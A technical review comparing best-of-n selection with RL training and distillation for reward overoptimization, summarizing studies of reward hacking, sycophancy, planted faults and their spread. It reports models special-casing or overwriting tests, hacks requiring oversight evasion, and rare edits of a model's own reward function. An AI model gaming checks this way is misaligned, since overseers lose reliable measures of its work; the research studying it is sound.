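A KL penalty discourages raising the proxy score without raising quality. Exponential tilting raises the mean proxy score by 1/β and mean quality by 0.6/β, so it preserves the relation between them. Raising the proxy score alone requires more divergence from the reference model because it produces combinations of score and quality that were rare in that model.

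| Change | Gain in proxy score | Gain in quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.9 |
| Exponential tilting | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.3 |
| Shift in the proxy score only | 3.24 | 0 | 8.2 |

Jenner claimed that updates to a model's parameters can destroy correlations in a way that selection doesn't, even when both reach the same proxy score, but he was unsure what kinds of change real training makes. Chan replied that they didn't disagree, and had already pointed out that selection strong enough to move 30 nats from the base model would not clearly be safe either. How far real training departs from exponential tilting, and in which direction, remains an empirical question.

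### A model whose abilities compete

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, suggested one way in which training could go wrong. In their model, an answer combines the outputs of three components. Component A tries to be true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. If the components produce the values a, b and c, then

truth = αa + βb

persuasiveness = αa + γc,

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Developers can measure only persuasiveness. Selection leaves the weights alone and picks persuasive answers, while training changes the weights and leaves the components as they were.

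Suppose the weights start at 1/3 each, every component's output has a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Training for persuasiveness then puts all the weight on C. Selection needs about 36 candidates to reach the same persuasiveness.

| | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| One answer before training | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best of 36 answers | 2.00 | 1.17 |
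| One answer after training | 2.00 | 0 |

The result reverses if A has an average truth of 2 and C an average truth of 1. Training then puts all the weight on A and reaches 2, while best-of-36 reaches 1.5 at the same persuasiveness. In this model, training strengthens whatever component causes high scores, so the outcome depends on whether that component also causes quality.

Paul Christiano objected that the whole effect comes from the trained model's limited capacity. In his view, the model can't produce the distribution that selection produces, so it can't increase truth and persuasiveness together as selection does. He argued that with a KL penalty, training and selection can differ in this way only because of such a limit. Without the penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, although he thought training and selection seemed quite similar in practice.

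Marks replied that the model would be limited even if the weights could take any values, because it can only combine three fixed distributions. He found it plausible that a real network also can't represent the tilted distribution well. But both were uncomfortable with the assumption that abilities compete for a fixed total, which leads almost directly to the conclusion. Marks also doubted that the model explains the overoptimization seen in experiments. In his model, more selection always brings more truth, whereas real best-of-n can also overoptimize.

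### A single faulty score

Even perfect exponential tilting can do much worse than best-of-n when the scores contain large errors. In Chan's earlier example of one faulty sentence that scores 100,000 among a million that score between 0 and 100, best-of-100 rarely returns the faulty one. With β = 100, tilting makes a sentence that scores 100 just 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 0, but it gives the faulty sentence a weight of e^1000. All the others together have a weight of about 1.7 million, so the tilted policy returns the faulty sentence practically every time.

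The KL penalty is bounded, so it can't prevent this unless β is very large. Moving all the probability onto one of a million equally likely sentences produces a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats, which makes the penalty 13.8β. The gain in reward is nearly 100,000, so β has to exceed about 7,200 to stop the faulty sentence from dominating. If the developer caps scores at 100, tilting with β = 100 returns the faulty sentence about once in 630,000 times.

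Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about rewards with heavy tails, in which extreme scores are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that, for every large t, one answer in t² scores above t. Raising the share of answers that score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average reward, but only 0.0017 nats of divergence. If the extreme scores are errors, the new policy scores much higher than the reference model, but its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues add that training won't necessarily find such a policy, since that depends on how training proceeds.

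Selection can also fail when error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues analysed a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has much heavier tails than quality does, average quality falls back to the reference model's as the threshold rises, because nearly every accepted answer scored well because of error. Best-of-n should lose its benefit in the same way at very large n. If the error is independent and light-tailed, stronger optimization keeps improving quality under both threshold selection and KL-penalized training.

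The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. The reward model Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found inputs with higher scores, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Errors as extreme as Chan's may therefore be uncommon in reward models of this kind. Kwa and colleagues caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. Bounding the reward prevents the failure that heavy-tailed errors cause.

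### What distillation inherits and what it adds

A faithful copy of best-of-100 would return Chan's faulty sentence as rarely as best-of-100 does. Unlike a model trained to maximize reward, the copy has a fixed target, so a higher score is not an improvement if it moves the copy away from that target.

Fine-tuning on winners also gives the model whole answers to copy, including qualities that the reward model doesn't measure. In Jenner's example, the winners of best-of-1,000 are 1.94 standard deviations better than average, and a model that fits them well will learn this higher quality too. If the model is so limited that training can change only its mean proxy score, quality doesn't improve, but the best fit raises that mean by only 2.07 standard deviations, well short of the winners' 3.24. Going further would make the winning answers less probable under the model. Methods that train on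 the model's own answers with a quantile reward are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model then gets information about the winners only through scores and a KL penalty, so Marks's concern about limited capacity applies more directly.

Distillation can lose this advantage when it is repeated. In the earlier example where worthless answers fill the top 1% of the ranking, three exact rounds of best-of-2 give an average gold reward of 0.81, close to the peak, but eight rounds give only 0.08. An operator who selects at inference time would have to generate 256 candidates for every query to get a reward that low. In summarization experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the proxy reward levelled off when the model copied best-of-n for a fixed n, and sooner for smaller n. It kept rising when they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps. A developer who uses a moving anchor therefore loses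 a natural stopping point and needs a gold reward to decide when to stop.

The moving anchor also changes which answers the reward model scores. If the reference model gives a kind of answer once in 10,000 draws, the reward model may have seen almost no examples of it in training. If the reward model ranks that kind of answer first, ten exact rounds of best-of-2 raise its frequency to about 10%, the same as selecting directly from 1,024 candidates. In real rounds, copying errors build up and can also make the candidates drift towards answers that the reference model would practically never write.

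### Whether a ranking-based reward resists hacking

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking than raw scores are, because it depends only on the ranking and penalizes bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. Using only the ranking clearly helps in Chan's example. A score of 100,000 puts the faulty sentence at quantile 1, barely above the next-highest sentence, so preferring it adds almost nothing to the reward.

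*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also supports bounding the reward. It proves that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of the ideal policy is at most proportional to B/β. The best reward within those limits is a threshold, which gives 0 to answers below a certain level and B to those above it. The log quantile is also bounded above, by 0, but not below. However, the proof that a threshold is best treats the learned reward as the user's real preference, so it doesn't cover a reward model that ranks answers wrongly.

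Ranking errors are the main weakness of the conjecture. When worthless answers fill the top of the ranking, an exact copy of best-of-n gives them as often as best-of-n does. The mild reward for excellence doesn't prevent this when n is large, because the matching penalty weight, 1/(n−1), is then small too. An answer at the top has a log quantile only 0.01 higher than one at the 99th percentile, but at n = 256 this makes the top answer 13 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the original model.

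Ranking can also discard useful information. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares best-of-n with exponential tilting on a set of five answers, where every probability can be calculated exactly. In one version, the scorer gives 0.90 to a worthless answer that makes up half of the reference model's output, and 0.85 to the best answer. Best-of-4 uses only the ranking, so the narrowness of this lead makes no difference. It returns the worthless answer 94% of the time, which lowers the average gold reward from the reference model's 0.31 to 0.05. Exponential tilting, set to reach the same average proxy score, returns the worthless answer 86% of the time and lowers the average gold reward to 0.13.

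In Wahi's other version, the scorer overrates two rare answers. Gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.68 when n = 8, then falls towards 0.10. Under tilting, it peaks at 0.67. At a proxy score of 0.92, past both peaks, both methods have a gold reward of about 0.4. Wahi concludes that neither method is safer in general, and that the risk depends on which answers the scorer overrates.

Sessa and colleagues compared proxy rewards and KL divergences in their main experiments, so they didn't test the conjecture. A direct test would train one model on log quantiles and another on raw scores, using the same reward model, and compare their gold rewards at the same proxy score. The conjecture is currently well supported for errors in the size of scores but poorly supported for errors in their order.

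### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found similar relations between proxy and gold scores under selection and reinforcement learning. Two later studies also used the same reward models for both methods, but to test ensembles, which combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on labels from a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter model by best-of-n, with up to 12,500 candidates, and by PPO. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization even in best-of-n. Using the lowest of the five scores, which is more cautious, did prevent it,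 as did subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average.

The cautious rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it unless Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model and noisy labels, PPO needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Training was therefore harder to protect from overoptimization than selection in this experiment, but it also moved much further from the reference model. Best-of-12,500 is about 8.4 nats away, while some PPO runs went beyond 150 nats, although the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The result doesn't establish that PPO was more harmful at an equal proxy score.

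Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. During PPO training of a summarization policy, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This supports the concern about a moving anchor, since the policy drifted towards answers where the preference data did little to make the reward models agree.

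Ensembles improved the results of both selection and training, and worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs, but they couldn't remove errors that all the members shared. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and dialogue models overused stock answer formats.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that train directly on preference pairs, including DPO and IPO. They trained summarization models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With weak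 constraints, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none at the largest model size. This is mildly encouraging for BoNBoN, the distillation method whose contrast loss has the same form as IPO's. But BoNBoN also trains on a fixed set of pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that leaves the model underconstrained. BoNBoN's additional loss on winners may help constrain the model, although the study did not test it.

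### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A reward model that works well for selection can fail in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for software agents. Choosing among finished attempts with the first raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points, and with the second by 4.5. When the same models were used for reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with the first, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second.

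Shum and colleagues explain the difference by two properties that selection hardly tests. The first reward model was better at telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones across the whole range of scores, and its scores were about three times better calibrated, meaning closer to the real chance of success. Best-of-n only needs the reward model to rank a good attempt first, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. Distillation should fall between the two. Fine-tuning on winners uses only the top choice. A quantile reward removes calibration errors that leave the order unchanged, but it still depends on how the reward model ranks mediocre and bad answers.

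*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but with a fixed KL penalty, training would then barely improve the model. A poor result from training is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking.

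Reward hacking still occurs in recent training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The reported runs did not include best-of-n selection with the same rubrics, so we can't compare the two methods' declines.

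Matching a trained model's score by selection can be impractical. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that best-of-n from an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million candidates to match later checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run. The estimate extrapolates fitted lines far beyond the number of samples drawn, but it supports Jenner's suspicion that selection often looks safer because operators can't practically apply it as strongly as training.

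The most direct recent test is in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), which compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on the GenEval reward. This reward uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes. The paper counted an image as correct only if two other automatic judges both accepted it. On 258 new prompts about objects the detector knows, the original model was correct 27.2% of the time with one image. Choosing the best of 16 images with the GenEval reward raised this to 43.2%, while the trained model reached 54.6% with a single image.

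Training on the same reward thus produced more correct images, not just higher scores. Part of the trained model's lead may come from the judges, one of which resembles the reward. Bhatnagar checked this with human labels in a second comparison, where a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images. Over all 398 prompts, the trained model led by 5.5 percentage points according to the human labels and by 10.8 points according to the detector-based judge. That judge erred mostly by rejecting correct images from the original model, and it did not accept wrong images from the trained model especially often.

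The selected images showed clearer signs of hacking. A judge that, like the picker, was a vision-language model accepted 34.7% of the incorrect selected images but only 18.8% of the incorrect images from the trained model. Selection had favoured mistakes that such models tend to miss. In this comparison, filtering weakened the link between looking right and being right more than Davidad's argument would suggest.

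## Side effects of training on selected answers

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training on the selected answers changes them, so training can alter behaviour that the reward model never scored, on prompts outside the training set.

### How training changes more than the score

Fine-tuning on a winning answer reinforces its greeting, layout and reasoning along with the words that made it win. Over many winners, features that didn't affect selection should be about as common as they were in the reference model's answers. If 30% of those answers open with a compliment and compliments don't affect the reward model's scores, about 30% of the winners will open with one, and a model that imitated best-of-n exactly would keep that rate.

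Real training can still change the rate of a feature, for several reasons:

- **The reward model favours it on some prompts.** If bullet points help answers to coding questions win, training makes them more common there, and the model may start to use them in letters of condolence. Best-of-n would score the candidate letters themselves, and might prefer one without bullet points.
- **The sampling settings distort it.** If the model picks one of two possible words 30% of the time, it picks that word 23% of the time at temperature 0.7 and never at temperature zero. Training on such samples strengthens the model's majority habits.
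- **The sample is small.** Among 500 winners, the share with a 30% feature is typically off by about 2 percentage points, and several passes through the same examples can teach the model the accident.

Sampling settings and small samples can affect the trained model independently of selection. An experiment therefore also needs a model trained on unselected answers to measure the effect of selection.

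### Models with planted faults

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, included such a control in a study of consistency training, which makes a model agree with itself across samples or wordings of a prompt. Many of these methods train a model on its own selected answers. The study reports 602 runs on seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. A typical run had three stages:

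1. Fine-tune a model on examples that plant a fault.
2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use one of the methods to choose or produce a training answer for each.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on these answers and measure the fault again.

The study used four faults. Models with the reward hacking fault cheated on tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected results. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, in this case risky financial advice. Models with a spurious correlation rated restaurant reviews as positive because the reviews mentioned ambiance. Sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

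Five methods generated training answers. The method closest to best-of-n draws three answers and keeps the one whose tokens have the highest average probability under the model. Another uses a separate ranking model to choose among answers produced by three decoding procedures. Of the other three, one keeps answers that agree across formats, one has the model revise a draft, and one attaches the model's own score to its answer.

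The table compares these five methods with two others. The control trains on one answer per prompt, generated at temperature zero, with no scoring or selection. In the last column, an independent reward model from the Skywork family picks the best of several candidates, which is the closest the study comes to distilling best-of-n. Each cell gives the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which the fault became less common. All results come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

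| Fault | Rate before | Five methods | Control, no selection | Reward model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 (58%) | −7.1 (70%) | −6.2 (65%) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −1.8 (61%) | −0.8 (80%) | −0.5 (75%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −0.3 (46%) | +1.2 (40%) | +1.7 (40%) |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 (24%) | −0.7 (30%) | +1.5 (10%) |

Training usually made reward hacking rarer, even though the training answers came from a model that hacked most of the time. The control reduced it about as much as training on the reward model's choices did, so selection can't be the main cause of the drop in those runs. The results varied widely. The method with the separate ranking model clearly beat the control, lowering reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points with a standard deviation of 28.6. But its candidates came from unusual decoding procedures, which may matter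 more than the ranking.

Selection appears to worsen sycophancy more than any other fault. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the increase, because average sycophancy didn't rise in the control, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. Sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 control runs, compared with 2 of the 20 reward-model runs, and that difference could easily be chance. In direct comparisons, only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control. The control also used temperature zero, while most of the other methods sampled at higher temperatures.

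Averaged over the five methods, training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Developers normally start distillation from an instruction-tuned model, so the second figure is probably the better guide to the effect in practice, although training may raise sycophancy more in other instruction-tuned models.

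Results differed again at 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behavior harder to disrupt. They found some support for a link with coherence in the training answers, where sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise while the hacks varied widely. The results at this size are exploratory because each combination of model and method had only one random seed.

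Two other methods in the study adjust the training loss instead of selecting answers. They cut reward hacking by about 50 points, but the resulting models averaged only 0.28 and 0.26 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 0.25. Some of the drop in reward hacking may therefore reflect a loss of ability.

### How much selection alone could change

Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. Africa and Mani also prove that if η rises with the score, the best of k candidates is at least as likely to be faulty as a single answer, and its fault rate never falls as k grows. If η falls with the score, the reverse holds. As with average gold reward, this follows because the fault rate after selection is the average of η over winning scores, and those scores rise with k.

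If the curve of η is nearly flat, selection can hardly change the fault rate, however many candidates there are, because an average of η must lie within the range of η.

Africa and Mani estimated how the fault rate varies with score by sorting candidates into ten groups by score and measuring the rate in each. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, with scores from the separate ranking model, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If the rate changes steadily along the ranking, best-of-3 shifts the average by about 2 points, and no number of candidates can shift it by more than 4.5. Training on answers from the five methods raised reward hacking in the two models of this size by an average of 23 points.

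One slope was clearer. In the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate ranged from about 86% to 93% and was lower among the highest-scoring answers than among the lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani link this slope to the increase in hacking at 70 billion parameters, but under their own proposition, such a slope implies that selection should make hacking slightly rarer.

Training reduced reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B by about the same amount for every number of candidates (k) tested. This included k = 1, where there is only one answer and so no selection.

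| How the training answer is chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Separate ranking model | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Model's own score | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

The size of these effects is uncertain because the reported changes could be relative or in percentage points. Africa and Mani give a starting rate of 22.8% for this test. In a related test with the same starting rate, they report a fall of 39%, which can't be in percentage points because the rate would drop below zero. If the figures in the table are relative changes, the largest is a fall of only 5 percentage points.

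Training can have an effect even at k = 1 if the training answers aren't a fair sample of the model's own answers. A fair sample should teach the model nothing new, but these methods used low temperatures, excluded unlikely tokens or added text such as a score, and each run trained on a small set of answers. Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to this kind of shift between the training answers and the model's normal output, but they don't give a complete causal account.

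Together, the curves and the controls suggest that selecting at inference time would barely change the fault rate where the curve is flat, yet training on the same answers did change it. This is an inference because Africa and Mani didn't run best-of-n on the evaluation prompts as an alternative to training. It doesn't mean that training is worse, since the change was often an improvement. The inference may also not apply to the rise in sycophancy with the Skywork reward model, because the published curves cover three other selection methods. That reward model may score agreeable answers higher, in which case best-of-n would return more of them too.

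Training also made the faulty models comply more with harmful requests, a behaviour unrelated to the methods' scores. Their average on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 0.003 before the final stage to 0.113 after it, which is still low on a scale where 1 means full and useful compliance. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani treat the rise as a deterioration in their main text and figure, which fits what the benchmark measures, but in one appendix passage they treat higher scores as safer and call the rise an improvement. Without the same measurement for the control, the rise is evidence about fine-tuning on a model's own answers in general, not about selection.

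These results come from models whose faults the researchers planted, and a planted fault may be easier to dislodge or strengthen than one that developed over ordinary training. The sycophancy fault, for example, came from about 20 examples of one kind of arithmetic problem. The test for reward hacking had only 24 tasks, and language models judged many of the study's answers. Most of the selection scores came from the faulty model itself, whereas a developer who distils best-of-n would normally use a reward model trained on human preferences. The study didn't test deliberate deception.

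### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

A training set can contain only good outcomes and still teach a bad habit. The clearest demonstration is by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which they counted as a hack. The training data came from three steps:

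1. Generate ten solutions per problem, with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them.
2. For each problem, keep one solution that isn't a hack, picked at random. Drop problems where all ten are hacks.
3. Fine-tune on the kept solutions with the system prompt removed.

The system prompt made GPT-4o-mini hack 28% of the time. A language model checked the solutions and the researchers removed two or three more hacks by hand, leaving a training set of 146 solutions with no hacks. After training, the model still hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the system prompt left in. The model trained on hacks may have learned to hack mainly when it saw the prompt, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates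 the effect.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a workaround and then wrote honest code. Fine-tuning reinforced those thoughts along with the code. When ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same data, the hacking rate rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In all three models, the rate ended up higher than after training with the system prompt left in. Hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini can pick up from its own text are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. Training on the code alone would test the reasoning explanation more directly.

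Ordinary distillation of best-of-n uses the same prompt for sampling and training. The closest condition in this experiment kept the system prompt, and GPT-4o-mini's hacking fell. The risk is greater for developers who use a special prompt to get better candidates and then delete it from the training data. If they applied the same filter at inference time instead, it would reject each hack that appeared and leave the model's tendency to think about hacking unchanged.

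### Hacks that spread to other tasks

In these experiments the test problems resembled the training problems. Researchers had earlier tested whether a model rewarded for small hacks would go on to commit different ones. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. In each of 15 rounds, the model gave five answers to each prompt and was fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. The prompts came from four sets of multiple-choice questions where a dishonest answer, such as one that agreed with the user's opinion, earned a higher reward.

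On four sets of questions not used in training, the trained model hacked 2.6 times as often as it did before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a set about an email assistant to 19 points on one about choosing code. The model also reasoned more about what the user believed and how someone would evaluate its answer, even though the selector scored only the final answer.

The experiment is similar in form to distilling best-of-5, but its conditions were extreme because every training prompt rewarded hacking and the hacks were easy to find. A related experiment from the same project suggests that part of such an effect can come from fine-tuning itself. In most settings, even fine-tuning on honest and harmless answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo hack more than it did without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on hacks raised the rate further, to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the best comparison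 model.

Later studies have found similar spread in newer models. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes expert iteration with GPT-4o-mini in which the model could reflect on earlier attempts before trying again. Finding high-reward answers this way may have made the model more likely to learn to game its tasks than standard expert iteration did. In very rare cases, the trained model edited its own reward function.

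*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a larger effect. After fine-tuning on hacks that did little harm, successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Hacking generalised more strongly in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking generalise. Fine-tuning on deliberately chosen hacks also means that a much larger share of the training examples are hacks than when a reward model sometimes picks one by mistake.

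### When the signal comes from another model

Filtering the training text doesn't always remove what a model learns from it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied students that learn from a misaligned teacher. Teacher and student began as the same well-behaved model, and the researchers then fine-tuned the teacher on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers to harmless prompts and the teacher only reports how probable it finds each token. Training then makes a token more or less likely according to

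ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

The student became misaligned although its training data contained no text written by the teacher. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, the teachers 83.3% and the students 67.2%, on average.

To test whether students became misaligned because the teacher's approval reinforced their occasional harmful answers, Askin and colleagues used another language model to remove misaligned answers before each update. The filter kept 80–85% of the students' answers. After three passes through the prompts, the students were as misaligned as those trained without a filter. In the answers that remain, the teacher still prefers some tokens to others, and training on those small preferences makes the student misaligned.

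Further tests separated the teacher's effect from that of the data. In one test with Qwen3-14B, the researchers kept a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring and changed only which misaligned model had written the training answers. The student's average misalignment on four kinds of prompt was 52.8% with one model's answers and 51.7% with the other's. With a teacher misaligned on summarizing sports texts, the figures were 12.8% and 16.4%. The data did affect how much of the teacher's behaviour passed to the student, and students trained on mathematics problems picked up much less of it.

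In self-distillation, by contrast, no second model supplies preferences about every token. If teacher and student are identical, the difference above is zero for every token, so no preferences transfer. Distilling best-of-n adds only the effect of selection, which depends solely on an answer's reward quantile. A new fault can therefore come from the reward model's ranking or from imperfect training, but not from a misaligned teacher. Developers lose this protection when they train on selected answers from a different model, as the makers of Marathoner did. Filtering the answers is then weak evidence that the student is safe.

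### Preventing unwanted spread

The most direct remedy is to correct the scorer. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems, where it could earn the reward by overwriting the function that tested its code. It found this loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. The paper reports hacking in about 79% of cases in the final evaluation, compared with about 0% for a model trained without the loophole. In another 14% of cases, the model solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own test function, because training had reinforced the habit even where it wasn't needed.

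Developers don't always know where the loopholes are. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the resulting damage. Developers include an instruction in the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. The instruction can then account for the behaviour, so training changes how the model behaves in other contexts less. This is the reverse of the perfect-labels experiment, where the instruction was present during sampling and absent during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the method reduced learned reward hacking, sycophancy, reliance on spurious correlations and toxicity, with limited disruption to the abilities the training was meant to teach. Instructions that strongly elicited the behaviour from the original model tended to work best.

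The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters hacked a number puzzle nearly 100% of the time when their training prompt included a sentence that hinted at passing the test. Without that sentence, they almost never hacked. They had still learned how to hack, so a user's prompt that resembles the training instruction might bring the behaviour back.

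A model's beliefs about hacking seem to matter less than the prompt it sees during training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to hack also became more misaligned on other tests, while models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The study also tested whether fine-tuning on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would have the same benefit. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but this didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

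*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels training prompts by how the answers will be evaluated. The aim is for the model to learn how its behaviour should change as the evaluation gets stronger, and then to behave as a stronger evaluation would require. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

Some faults can also be reversed afterwards. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on one kind of good answer, and misalignment fell to nearly zero in most cases, even when the good answers were for a different task from the harmful ones. The models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, which may have made recovery easier. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before training a model on its own answers, and testing for it again afterwards in a model of the size the developer will use.

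These experiments used reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on chosen examples, so how well the remedies work for distilled best-of-n is an open question. A developer who suspects that the reward model favours flattery could add "flatter the user" to each prompt when fine-tuning on the winning answers. But the model might also learn to associate the real improvements in those answers with the instruction, and lose some of them when the instruction is removed.

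## What can be inspected and audited in each case

With best-of-n, an operator can use the saved candidates and scores to trace a bad answer back to the selection decision behind it. In a distilled model, however, the effects of selection are spread through the weights.

### What a selection log makes possible

With best-of-n selection, an operator can save every candidate for each prompt, along with the scores and the versions of the reference model and reward model. If a bad answer beat the runner-up by a wide margin, that suggests a serious scoring error. If the margin was narrow, the answer might have lost under a slightly different reward model. The operator can also run several tests on the saved records without generating new answers.

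- Rescoring the saved candidates with a corrected reward model gives exactly the answer that the system would have returned with that reward model.
- Replaying the choice with fewer candidates shows how the strength of selection affects the result. If k of the n candidates are picked at random, the one ranked i-th from the top wins with probability C(n−i, k−1)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 8 and k = 4, the top candidate wins 50% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. A larger n requires new draws.
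- Switching selection off means picking one saved candidate at random. It is an ordinary draw from the reference model, so it shows what the user would have received without the reward model.

These tests help to find where a fault comes from. If it is as common among all the candidates as among the winners, it comes from the reference model. If it is more common among the winners, the reward model favours it or something correlated with it. An auditor who labels the faults can also use the same log to plot fault rate against score, the curve that Africa and Mani used to predict the effect of selection.

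### A log of eight candidates

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to refreeze thawed chicken, which depends on how the chicken was thawed. The table shows a made-up log for best-of-8, and its last column gives the score minus 0.01 for every word.

| Words | Score | Correct? | Score with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.1 | Yes | 0.65 |
| 60 | 1.4 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 80 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.70 |
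| 110 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.2 | No | 0.70 |
| 190 | 2.7 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 240 | 3.0 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 310 | 3.6 | No | 0.50 |

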